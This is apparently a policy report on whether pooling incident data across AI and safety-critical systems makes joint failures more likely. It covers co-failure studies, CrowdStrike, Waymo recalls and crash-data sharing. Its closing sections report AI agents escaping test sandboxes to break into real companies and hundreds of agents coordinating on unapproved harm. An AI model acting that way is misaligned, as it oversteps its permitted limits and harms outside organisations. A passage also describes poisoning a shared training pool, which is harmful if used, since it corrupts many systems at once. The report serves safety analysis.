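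Tieman and Markou (2026) provide further evidence in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match, which accounts for wrong answers that are common across models. They measured how similarly each pair wrote by how much better the two models' responses to unrelated prompts compressed together than separately. Pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after adjustment for accuracy and for the meaning of what they wrote, though the association was modest (average correlation −0.22).

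The finding that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong is less certain. Accurate models mostly miss hard questions, where they may all choose the same plausible wrong answer. When the answer key is wrong, they will also give the same correct answer and be scored as making the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found models only slightly more similar on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main explanation. But their baseline treated all wrong options as equally likely.

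There is also less evidence about what causes these shared errors than about whether they occur. Controlled experiments show that sharing data can make small models fail together. The studies of large language models compared finished products, whose developers may have used similar data, architectures and training on human feedback. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists all three as possible causes but cannot separate them. Operators therefore can't use these correlations to estimate how much training on pooled incidents would raise the chance of a joint failure.

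### From test questions to real operation

Models on a benchmark all face the same inputs, unlike cars on different streets. In operation, a person or another safeguard may also catch a wrong output before it does harm. A co-failure rate of 5% on mathematics problems therefore does not estimate how often real systems will have accidents together. This rate is more relevant when many systems face the same input, as they might in an unusual storm or a deliberate attack.

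*Monoculture or Multiplicity* tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar but rarely all failed the same person. Someone applying for a loan or calling a taxi also has access to far fewer than 50 systems, and all the systems in a small group will fail together at least as often as all those in any larger group that includes it.

Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine commercial systems for text, images and speech between 2020 and 2022, using 1.7 million inputs. In every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded together more often than the baseline predicted. When one system improved, it improved mostly on inputs that the others already handled correctly, and less on those where a user had no good alternative.

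The same researchers compared three AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The models' results coincided more than expected on darker skin and slightly less than expected on lighter skin, while the dermatologists showed no such difference. The pattern could arise because all three models were trained on too few images of darker skin, but the comparison doesn't establish this.

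Even the study of commercial products used test datasets, and the researchers did not know how the companies had trained the systems or where customers were using them. They could show that the products failed on the same inputs, but not whether those failures had harmed anyone.

Tieman and Markou cite a real-world case, the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. But agents that work together can influence one another, so this is weak evidence about whether separately trained models would make the same mistake on their own.

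## When does pooling incidents make a joint failure more likely?

Correlation can rise after pooling even when everyone is safer. If operators use the pool to remove failures unique to each system, most of the remaining failures will be ones the systems share. A joint failure becomes more likely only if pooling adds more shared failures than it removes. A simple calculation shows that a little similarity between the systems can be enough for this to happen.

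### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two systems, one backing up the other, face a million occasions. On 990,000 of these, conditions are familiar and each system fails with probability 0.01. On the other 10,000, conditions are rare and difficult, such as during freak storms, and each system fails half the time. Within each kind of occasion, the two systems fail independently.

In a million occasions, each system fails 9,900 times in familiar conditions and 5,000 times in rare ones, so its failure probability is 0.0149. The two systems fail together on 99 familiar occasions and 2,500 rare ones, so the joint failure probability is 0.0026. Rare occasions are only 1% of the total but produce 96% of the joint failures. Eckhardt and Lee described this uneven difficulty.

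Now suppose that the operators pool written reports. Most reports concern familiar conditions, because most failures happen there. Each team repairs its own system, which lowers the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.001 in familiar conditions but leaves it unchanged on the rare occasions.

| Per million occasions | Before pooling | After pooling reports | If both systems also fail on exactly the same occasions |
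|---|---|---|---|
| One given system fails | 14,900 | 5,990 | 5,990 |
| Both systems fail | 2,599 | 2,501 | 5,990 |
| Chance that the second fails, given that the first has | 17% | 42% | 100% |

Pooling reports helps someone who relies on a single system much more than it helps someone who relies on the backup. Single-system failures fall by 60%, to a probability of 0.0060, but joint failures fall by only about 4%. Pooling already removes 98 of the 99 joint failures in familiar conditions, so it can't do much more there.

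After pooling, the conditional failure probability rises from 17% to 42%, although both kinds of failure become rarer. The systems failed together about 12 times as often as independent systems with the same failure rates would before pooling, and about 70 times as often afterwards. A regulator who tracked only correlation would wrongly conclude that pooling was harmful.

If the reports also cut the failure probability on rare occasions from 0.5 to 0.4, joint failures would fall to 1,601, which is 38% below the original number. This modest improvement would prevent far more joint failures than the tenfold improvement in familiar conditions.

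### How much sameness cancels the gain

In the example so far, each team wrote its own repair. Suppose instead that the operators share training data, and that this makes both systems fail on exactly the same occasions. Each system still fails 5,990 times, but every failure is now a joint failure. The joint failure probability is therefore 0.0060, which is 2.3 times its value before any pooling.

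Complete sameness is an extreme case. For partial sameness, let the systems behave identically on a share w of each kind of occasion, and as they did after pooling reports on the rest. Then

joint failures per million = (1 − w) × 2,501 + w × 5,990

If w is 3%, there are 2,606 joint failures, slightly more than the original 2,599, even though each system fails 60% less often. If w is 10%, joint failures are about 10% more common than originally.

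The threshold is low because pooling reduced joint failures only slightly. If the reports had also cut the failure probability on rare occasions to 0.4, w would have to reach about 29% to cancel the gain. Operators who learn about rare conditions can therefore accept much more sameness than operators who only learn about familiar ones.

The more reliable two systems are, the less correlation between their failures it takes for pooling to make a joint failure more likely. Suppose two systems each fail once in 1,000 occasions, independently, so both fail together once in a million. Pooling cuts each system's failures tenfold, to 100 per million occasions. If one of those 100 failures coincides with a failure of the other system because of something the operators shared, the joint failure rate returns to one in a million.

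The size of w in any real industry depends on what the operators share and how much of their own work they keep, and can't be calculated from this arithmetic.

### When the pool lacks an example

Sharing data doesn't automatically make joint failures more likely, because a pool contains more data than any one company's collection. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes mathematically how often several models trained on one dataset all get the same input wrong.

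Cohen and colleagues separate two causes of failure. The first is an unlucky random choice in training, which can make one model fail where another would succeed. The second is a rare case missing from the data, which can leave all the models with the same blind spot. Training more models on the same data can help with the first cause but not the second. They prove that in the worst case only more data can remove the shared blind spot. The chance of a blind spot shrinks exponentially as the data grow, so each tenfold reduction in that chance takes about the same additional amount of data.

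Their reasoning can be applied to two companies that each have 1,000 recordings. Suppose that a hazard appears in one recording in 1,000, and that a system fails on the hazard if its training data contain no example:

| | One given company lacks an example | Both lack an example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate collections of 1,000 | 37% | 14% |
| One pool of 2,000 | 14% | 14% |
| One pool of 1,000 | 37% | 37% |

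Pooling all 2,000 recordings makes each company much less likely to have the blind spot but doesn't change the chance that both have it. The companies' blind spots are now perfectly correlated, but nobody is worse off. The joint risk rises only in the last row, where the companies rely on the pool and collect half as much data in total. This free-riding could easily make an otherwise useful pool harmful.

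Cohen and colleagues also show that, for a fixed amount of data, training two models on separate halves gives a better guarantee against joint failure in some settings than training one model on all the data and using it twice. This result assumes that some rule the models could learn is always right, and the improvement is only a logarithmic factor. In the example above, splitting the data would not reduce joint failures and would make each system worse. The stronger reason to worry about shared data is that it may contain mistakes that every participant then learns.

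### One update, 8.5 million machines

The clearest case of a shared safeguard causing a joint failure is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. CrowdStrike sells security software that watches customers' computers for attacks. It pools threat information from those computers in a central service and uses what it learns from an attack on one customer to help protect the others. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, compared this to "community immunity" in testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2024). The company sent out 10 to 12 threat-information updates a day.

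At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike sent an update meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques. Windows computers that received it began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled surgeries, and the outage disrupted emergency call systems. At first, someone had to repair each machine by hand, and it took ten days to get about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors back online.

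CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a counting error in February. The company had added a type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the program never needed the missing value. On July 19, one of the new rules required a real comparison in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list, and crashed. Windows crashed too because the program was running in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

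Several checks had missed the error. The automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the last field. A separate program checked new rules on the assumption that the machines would supply 21 values. Four earlier rules of the same type had worked, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists those successes among the reasons for releasing the new ones. The safe landings before the Burbank accident had created similar false confidence.

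CrowdStrike already released its software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also keep some of their machines one or two versions behind. But threat information skipped these stages and went to all customers in one session. Meyers told The Record that the company had not treated it as code because it was strictly configuration information. For safety, that distinction mattered less than whether machines acted on the information automatically, since a written description of the same attack technique, sent to the same customers, could not have crashed their computers.

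Differences between machines limited the damage. The update did not affect Mac or Linux computers, or Windows computers that were offline during those 78 minutes.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made the program check the length of its list before reading from it, and added tests that use a real comparison in every field. The most important change for joint failure is that it now releases threat information in stages and lets customers delay it. Its *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the software can now detect repeated crashes and switch the machine to a safe mode, and customers can lock their machines to a particular version of the threat information.

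Under these changes, a delayed machine is slightly more exposed to a new attack because, as Meyers told the House, customers who wait do not have the latest threat information. It is also less likely to fail along with all the others. Delay is probably worthwhile for a hospital's most important computers, but less so during a fast-moving attack.

CrowdStrike could also have drawn on a written lesson from an earlier failure. A written report can't crash computers, but companies don't have to act on it. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that Symantec, another security company, had crashed Windows computers with a faulty update in 2007, and he asked whether CrowdStrike had considered that case. After that failure, Symantec began releasing updates gradually, built a way to return machines automatically to a working state, and moved code out of the kernel. CrowdStrike had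 adopted staged releases for its software but not for its threat information, and it announced automatic recovery only after its own outage.

### A common database of AI failures

Pooled training data could spread mistakes less noticeably. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined the security of deployed systems with millions of users and proposed a public database of machine-learning failures, modelled on the public list of vulnerabilities in ordinary software. Developers of object detectors, for example, would submit videos in which their systems missed an important object or detected one that wasn't there.

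Developers can use the database in two ways. If the labels follow a standard format, they can train their own systems directly on the videos. They can also use it just to learn that a certain kind of failure exists, then collect their own data or build their own safeguard. Both uses alert developers to a danger they didn't know about, but the second keeps their solutions more separate.

Training directly on the videos is faster, and it may be the only option a small developer can afford. But it could also make a joint failure more likely in several ways. Evtimov and colleagues do not discuss these in their proposal, so what follows is mostly reasoning about what could go wrong.

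Shared labels can make a joint failure more likely because they replace each company's separate judgement. Suppose that one company treats a large plastic bag on the road as an obstacle and another treats it as harmless. If a vehicle carries both companies' detectors, the disagreement is a useful warning. If both companies adopt a standard label, the disagreement disappears, and if that label is wrong, both detectors will be wrong. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that agreement among similar models can look like corroboration when it only reflects a shared weakness. Shared labels would therefore also weaken another of the 2020 proposals, to have several models check one another. Like a label, a written report contains one team's interpretation, but engineers elsewhere can read the evidence and disagree.

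Pooling can cause **overfitting to recorded incidents**, where a system learns the details of its examples instead of the general pattern. If most of the videos of missed pedestrians come from rainy nights, a detector could get better on rainy nights and worse in snow. In the worked example, suppose pooling cuts familiar failures tenfold but raises the failure probability on rare occasions from 0.5 to 0.6. Each system then fails 53% less often than it did originally, but joint failures rise by 39%, to 3,601 per million, even though the systems fail independently within each kind of occasion. A written report can also draw too much attention to past incidents, but each team decides for itself how far to generalise.

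**False or poisoned entries.** An honest contributor may mislabel a video, and an attacker may do so deliberately. For example, an attacker could submit many videos of lorries with a particular sticker, all labelled as showing a clear road. Every detector trained on them might learn to ignore lorries with that sticker. Without a pool, the attacker would have to get the videos into each company's data separately. A false written report could also mislead many companies, but engineers would have to believe it first, and they can try to reproduce the failure before they change anything.

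Developers could also use the database as a shared test, but this can stop working once everyone has trained on it. A high score then shows that a system handles those particular videos, and two systems with perfect scores could still fail together on anything the videos leave out. CrowdStrike's 12 fixed test cases had this weakness. Evtimov and colleagues argue similarly that a fixed benchmark assumes an attacker whose abilities never change, and that attackers have repeatedly defeated high-scoring defences when they knew how those defences worked. They describe a game of whack-a-mole, in which developers retrain on each new attack and attackers find another. If every developer retrains on the same attacks, the next successful one is more likely to work on all their systems. Sharing written reports avoids part of this problem because each company has to build its own test from the description,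 so the tests will differ.

These problems don't justify keeping failures secret. Developers who have never heard of projected road signs may all build cars that stop for them. The case for caution is much stronger when a lesson goes into many systems automatically than when people have to read it first.

### When a better algorithm makes the group worse off

The problems so far involve mistakes in what operators share. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing a better algorithm can do harm even without an unexpected shock.

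In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same set of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the remaining candidate it ranks highest. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The staff rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The values below come from the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

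| Choice | Average value of the person hired |
|---|---|
| Both firms use their own staff | 6.21 for each firm |
| One firm switches to the algorithm | 6.38 for that firm, 6.14 for the other |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 6.18 for each firm |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, both end up slightly worse off than if neither did.

Two firms hiring from the same candidates can do worse overall by sharing an algorithm than by relying on their own staff, even if the algorithm is somewhat more accurate, for two reasons. First, the firm that picks second has to take the runner-up from a ranking the first firm has already used, whereas its own ranking would add new information about the remaining candidates. Second, a firm that chooses more accurately leaves weaker candidates for its rival and has no reason to take that into account.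 If the algorithm were much more accurate than the staff, its accuracy would outweigh both effects.

The losses are often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples the total value falls by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, by about 0.2%. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm causes no such loss. In some cases a firm even does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

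Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when every firm acts in its own interest, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable total. (The 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) The result holds for any number of firms and algorithms, and assumes roughly that each ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

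*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which Raghavan later co-wrote, contains a stronger argument for pooling. In its simulations, firms chose from 1,000 candidates. The best results came from a shared algorithm that averaged every firm's separate estimate of each candidate. Separate algorithms came a close second, and a shared algorithm with only one estimate did worst. Averaging helped because every decision could use all the available information. But the simulated firms made independent errors, which mostly cancel out in an average, while an error that all the firms shared would remain.

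These results don't transfer directly to safety. Firms compete for candidates, so one firm's good choice leaves fewer good candidates for the next. When two driverless cars both detect a pedestrian, the second detection is as useful as the first. The 2021 theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a more accurate shared detector would make cars less safe on average.

The limit on lost value isn't reassuring about joint failures either, because it applies only to a total, and the total number of failures is the same whether or not they happen together.

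The incentives probably do carry over. A hospital that buys the best security software reduces its own risk but has little reason to consider that the neighbouring hospitals it would rely on in an outage have bought the same product.

### What a direct test would need

None of these researchers pooled incident records and then measured joint failures. Cohen and colleagues gave proofs but ran no experiment, and Evtimov and colleagues made a proposal. Bommasani and colleagues varied whether models shared data, but they used ordinary records about people rather than incident records.

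A direct test could start with several AI models that different teams had trained on their own data. Some teams would share nothing, some would exchange written reports of their models' failures, and others would exchange labelled recordings. Researchers would then run all the models on new cases, including rare ones that were not in the pool, and count both single and joint failures.

If the effects were like those in the worked example, the test would detect serious harm much more easily than a small benefit. On average, 10,000 trials would produce about 26 joint failures without pooling and 60 if the systems had become identical, a difference that chance would be unlikely to explain. But a 4% improvement would be hard to detect even with a million trials in each group, because the average numbers of joint failures would differ by only 98, and chance alone would typically make the observed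 counts differ by about 70.

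## What do driverless cars show about learning within a fleet and between companies?

A driverless car company can pass a lesson from one car to thousands of others in under two weeks, because it owns the cars and runs the same software in all of them. Rival companies share very little with each other. Driverless cars are therefore a useful test of how well shared learning works without barriers, and of what prevents it between companies.

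### How one car's mistake reaches every car

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company improves its driving software. An AI system called the Critic searches driving records for poor driving. Waymo then generates better ways of handling each event and trains the software on them. It tests the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem is fixed, and sends the software to the cars once it passes a safety review.

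Dmitri Dolgov, then the head of Waymo's self-driving technology, described turning one event into hundreds or even thousands of test variations by changing the position and speed of other road users (quoted in Automotive Fleet). The simulated traffic also reacts when the car brakes or swerves, according to Waymo (2026).

Aviation's reporting system is hard to copy because a driverless car has no pilot to notice a near miss. The Critic partly solves this problem, but the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one AI model. If that model doesn't recognise an unusual kind of roadworks, the car could drive into them and the Critic could fail to flag the error. However, each Waymo car has a separate layer of software that checks planned movements before the car makes them.

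### The school bus fault

A fault that Waymo introduced in 2025 is an example of this process. The company explained it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025, the company updated most of the fleet with software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind a stopped school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The old feature and the new predictions caused this behaviour only in combination.

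The first known case came on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, without a crash or a police citation. In October its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common and identified the cause. On October 30 a safety committee decided to issue an update before the next regular release, and between November 5 and 17 Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars. By then police had issued 12 citations for the behaviour.

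This was much faster than the response to the Therac-25 overdoses, when the manufacturer took months to repair eleven machines. But Waymo's cars kept passing school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November after the company said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo said it believed its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another Waymo car passing a bus that was picking up students in Austin on January 12, 2026.

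The Austin district has documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA's inquiry into the repair, opened in November 2026, covers 2,895 cars. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone sees it and reports it.

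### The freeway fault that came back

Waymo has recalled its cars over several problems, including one involving school buses. Such a recall usually means updating the software or limiting where the cars may drive, without taking them to a garage.

| Recall filed | Cars | What the cars could do | Waymo's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drive on past a stopped school bus | Software update |
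| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | Limits on where and when the cars drove, with a permanent fix still in development at the time |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Drive at speed into freeway construction zones | Software update and closer monitoring of planned roadworks |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving | No driverless freeway trips, with a permanent fix still in development |
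| November 2026 | 4,488 | Fail to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update |

In each of the first three filings, Waymo estimated that 100% of the listed cars had the defect. As the fleet grows, more cars repeat any one mistake.

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone, and five more such events followed on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

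Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Its update improved recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more priority, and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Every driverless car had the update by June 29. Waymo told NHTSA that freeway operations began to resume on June 25, while Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

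The update was not enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered the same construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Soon afterwards, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

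California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The company then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although the order applied only in California. It still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The state will lift its restrictions when Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

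The Burlingame closure shows how one fault can become a correlated failure. Every car passing a construction site gets nearly the same input, so if the software recognises the site badly, several cars may fail within hours. A software update that takes weeks to develop comes too late to prevent the repeat failures.

A restriction can work much faster because engineers can impose it before they understand exactly why the software failed. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep the whole fleet away from similar roads when flooding was likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Such a restriction takes all the cars out of service together, which inconveniences passengers but is much safer than letting them all fail together.

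### When the cars all need help at once

The worst stoppage of Waymo's fleet had a cause that tests of a single car would not have revealed. The cars could treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the San Francisco power cut in December 2025. But they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The power cut produced so many requests at once that the workers fell behind, and cars stood in the road until they received a reply.

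The remote workers were a backup that all the cars shared. Waymo's fix was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals with less help. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that such cars are "highly automated" but still depend on many people behind the scenes. To know how its fleet will behave in an emergency, a company therefore has to test those people's capacity as well as the software.

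### How the fleet compares with human drivers

Waymo's recalls don't show that its cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The company's own comparison suggests that they are much safer on ordinary streets. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, and Waymo publishes the data behind it:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
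|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance than human drivers would have had, regardless of who was at fault. Nearly half of that reduction came from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes. They had only 48% fewer rear-end collisions causing injury.

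Police don't hear about every crash between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% it assumes go unreported. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The airbag comparison isn't adjusted this way and shows a similar benefit, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favours Waymo, though less strongly. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's cars crashed more often than human drivers. Waymo's later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover different years and a different kind of crash.

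This evidence does not show whether Waymo's cars are safe on freeways, because the human crash rates in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways. Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, which means many of the miles were driven by versions no longer in use.

The comparison also can't show how much of the benefit comes from fleet learning, because nobody has run a similar fleet without shared updates. Waymo's cars have several kinds of sensor and no human driver who might be drunk or looking at a phone, so they might have been safer than human drivers even if each car had learned alone.

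An average crash rate also gives little information about the risk of many cars failing at once. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. If a faulty update caused one car in 80 to crash that badly in a single day, today's fleet would have about 56 such crashes, enough to cancel the entire reduction. Nothing like this has happened, and Waymo sent out its school bus repair in stages, which reduces the risk. But Waymo's 271 million miles can't rule it out, because they consist mostly of separate trips.

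### What rivals can learn from public reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, including every crash in which an airbag deploys or someone alleges an injury, and many with only minor damage. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days and many others monthly. The current version took effect in June 2025.

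The published reports give rivals a rough description of what happened. One report, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a collision in Austin between a pickup truck and a Waymo car that was preparing to change lanes. It gives the month, time and speed, but the day and street names are blanked out. Another, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists the weather, the road type, the software version and whether the car was operating in conditions it was built for. A company can ask NHTSA to keep the software version, the operating conditions and the written account of the crash confidential.

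A rival's engineers would also want to know what the car detected, what it expected the truck to do and why it chose its path. The order doesn't require companies to publish any of that.

It also leaves out most near misses. Waymo reported no collisions in the closed freeway lanes or from the school bus fault, so a system that collects only crash reports would have missed both problems. The public learned about them largely from police, schools, passengers' videos and recall filings.

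Recall filings are more useful to rivals than crash reports because they often explain the cause. Any company whose cars try not to block buses could read Waymo's school bus filing and check its own cars for the same conflict. But a company files a recall only after it or the regulator decides there is a safety defect, and by then the company has usually known about the problem for weeks.

International rules have a similar limit. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety incidents in service and report critical ones to the authority that approved the vehicle. This helps the authority demand a repair, but it doesn't give other manufacturers the details. European rules also require event recorders in new vehicles with advanced automation, but according to *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), these don't record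 in detail where an event happened, how the vehicles moved or what was going on around them.

### Why companies keep crash data to themselves

Sandhaus and colleagues wanted to know why companies rarely share more data than the law requires, even though tools for doing so already exist. They interviewed twelve employees of driverless car companies who worked with crash and near-crash data every day. They asked them how their companies managed and shared this data, what problems they had faced, and what arrangements they would ideally like.

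The interviews revealed two barriers. One is that the data take a lot of work to prepare and contain valuable knowledge about how a company improves its AI models. A collection of near misses reflects the company's choices about which events matter and how to label them, as well as where its software performs poorly. For example, if a company had labelled thousands of clips of cyclists emerging from behind parked vans, a rival could guess that its models handled them badly and see how it was trying to fix the problem. Even sharing such data between teams in the same company could be politically difficult.

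The other barrier is that the employees regarded safety knowledge as private property that gave their company an advantage over competitors. Better anonymisation wouldn't change their minds, because the company wants to keep the lesson itself private.

Twelve interviews can reveal reasons that outsiders overlooked, but they can't show how common those reasons are across the industry. The employees may also have had a different view from the executives and lawyers who decide what to release. But the employees' explanation fits the companies' behaviour. The datasets they publish mostly contain everyday driving, which is less useful for safety. Sandhaus and colleagues cite research in which object detectors trained on too few unusual cases found only 12.8% of objects, on an averaged measure of recall.

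### Sharing the situation without the solution

Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies could share virtual versions of dangerous road situations without revealing the models that handle them. The Safety Pool scenario database, led by the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI, already works in roughly this way. It held more than 250,000 scenarios by 2022. Organisations earn credits by contributing scenarios and can exchange them for other organisations' scenarios, so a company that contributes none has access to fewer.

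A scenario describes the road, the weather, and the positions and movements of everyone involved. One based on Waymo's school bus fault might have a bus stopped with its lights flashing, a car waiting behind it and children on the pavement. Each company would run its own software through the scene, so the companies would share a test problem without sharing code, labels or training recordings. One car might wait correctly, another might move off because it misread the lights, and a third might repeat Waymo's mistake. Engineers whose car failed would then have to find and repair the weakness in their own system.

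A drawback of this separation is that a simple reconstruction might not trigger a similar fault in another car, because Waymo's fault depended on how its software predicted the bus's movements. Companies would need to vary the scene, as Waymo does with its own events, and a written explanation of the cause would help them choose the variations. They would also have to keep adding new scenarios so that the tests don't become a fixed set like CrowdStrike's.

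The size of the database doesn't show that it has prevented crashes, because many scenarios may be near copies of one another, and credits could encourage companies to submit large numbers of easy ones. Better evidence would be a record of how often a shared scenario exposed a fault that a company didn't know about, and whether the company fixed it before a car encountered the same situation on the road. That record would show that the database had found real weaknesses, but to estimate how many crashes it had prevented, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without access.

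### Should companies have to share?

The argument for compulsory sharing is that the people at risk didn't choose between the companies. One company's fix doesn't protect a child crossing in front of a school bus if the approaching car belongs to another company. Companies also have little reason to share what they know to prevent crashes in rivals' cars. They have been able to share voluntarily for years, but have mostly shared ordinary driving data.

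The companies can reasonably reply that finding near misses takes expensive cars, monitoring and skilled engineers, and that each company has less reason to pay for these if rivals get the results for free. The total amount of safety knowledge could then fall. Compulsory reporting could also discourage companies from looking for near misses, since a company with a sensitive Critic would have more embarrassing events to report than one that barely checks.

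This objection is much stronger for recordings, labels and models than for descriptions of dangerous situations. Waymo's school bus filing explained an important fault in a few paragraphs without revealing the company's software. Recall filings already make such explanations public, and there is little sign that this has seriously damaged companies' competitive positions.

The risk of correlated failure also favours this distinction, because the material companies most want to protect is also the most likely to make their cars alike if everyone used it. A regulator could require companies to publish the scenario and cause of serious near misses while letting them keep their training data and repairs private. It would have to define a near miss by something outsiders can check, such as entering a closed lane or passing a stopped school bus. Otherwise the companies that search hardest for their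 own mistakes would have to disclose the most.

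## Do AI developers learn from one another's incidents?

AI developers, like driverless car companies, mostly investigate their failures in private. But on July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, and two days later its rival Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic found three, none of which it had noticed at the time. This is the clearest case so far of one AI developer learning from another's incident. Anthropic could learn from it because OpenAI chose to disclose it, though no law clearly required OpenAI to tell the public or its rivals.

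### Break-ins by four developers' models

Developers test how well their models can hack to learn what safeguards to add before release. During these tests, they turn off some safeguards and run the model in an environment that should have no open route to the internet. In a typical exercise, they ask the model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. In 2026, models from four developers broke into real organisations during such tests.

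| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of an Anthropic model breaks into outside systems. Nobody notices until August. |
| May | Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems. |
| July 11 | OpenAI's agents (models that act on computers by themselves) break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent, without knowing whose it was. |
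| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that the agents were its own. |
| July 24 | Anthropic finds three incidents, the earliest from April. |
| July 29 | Irregular, a company that runs tests for several developers, tells OpenAI about another incident. |
| August 5 | Meta confirms that one of its models hacked another company. |
| August | Anthropic finds the incident from January. |
| September 18 | Google confirms its three break-ins, which it had known about since July. |

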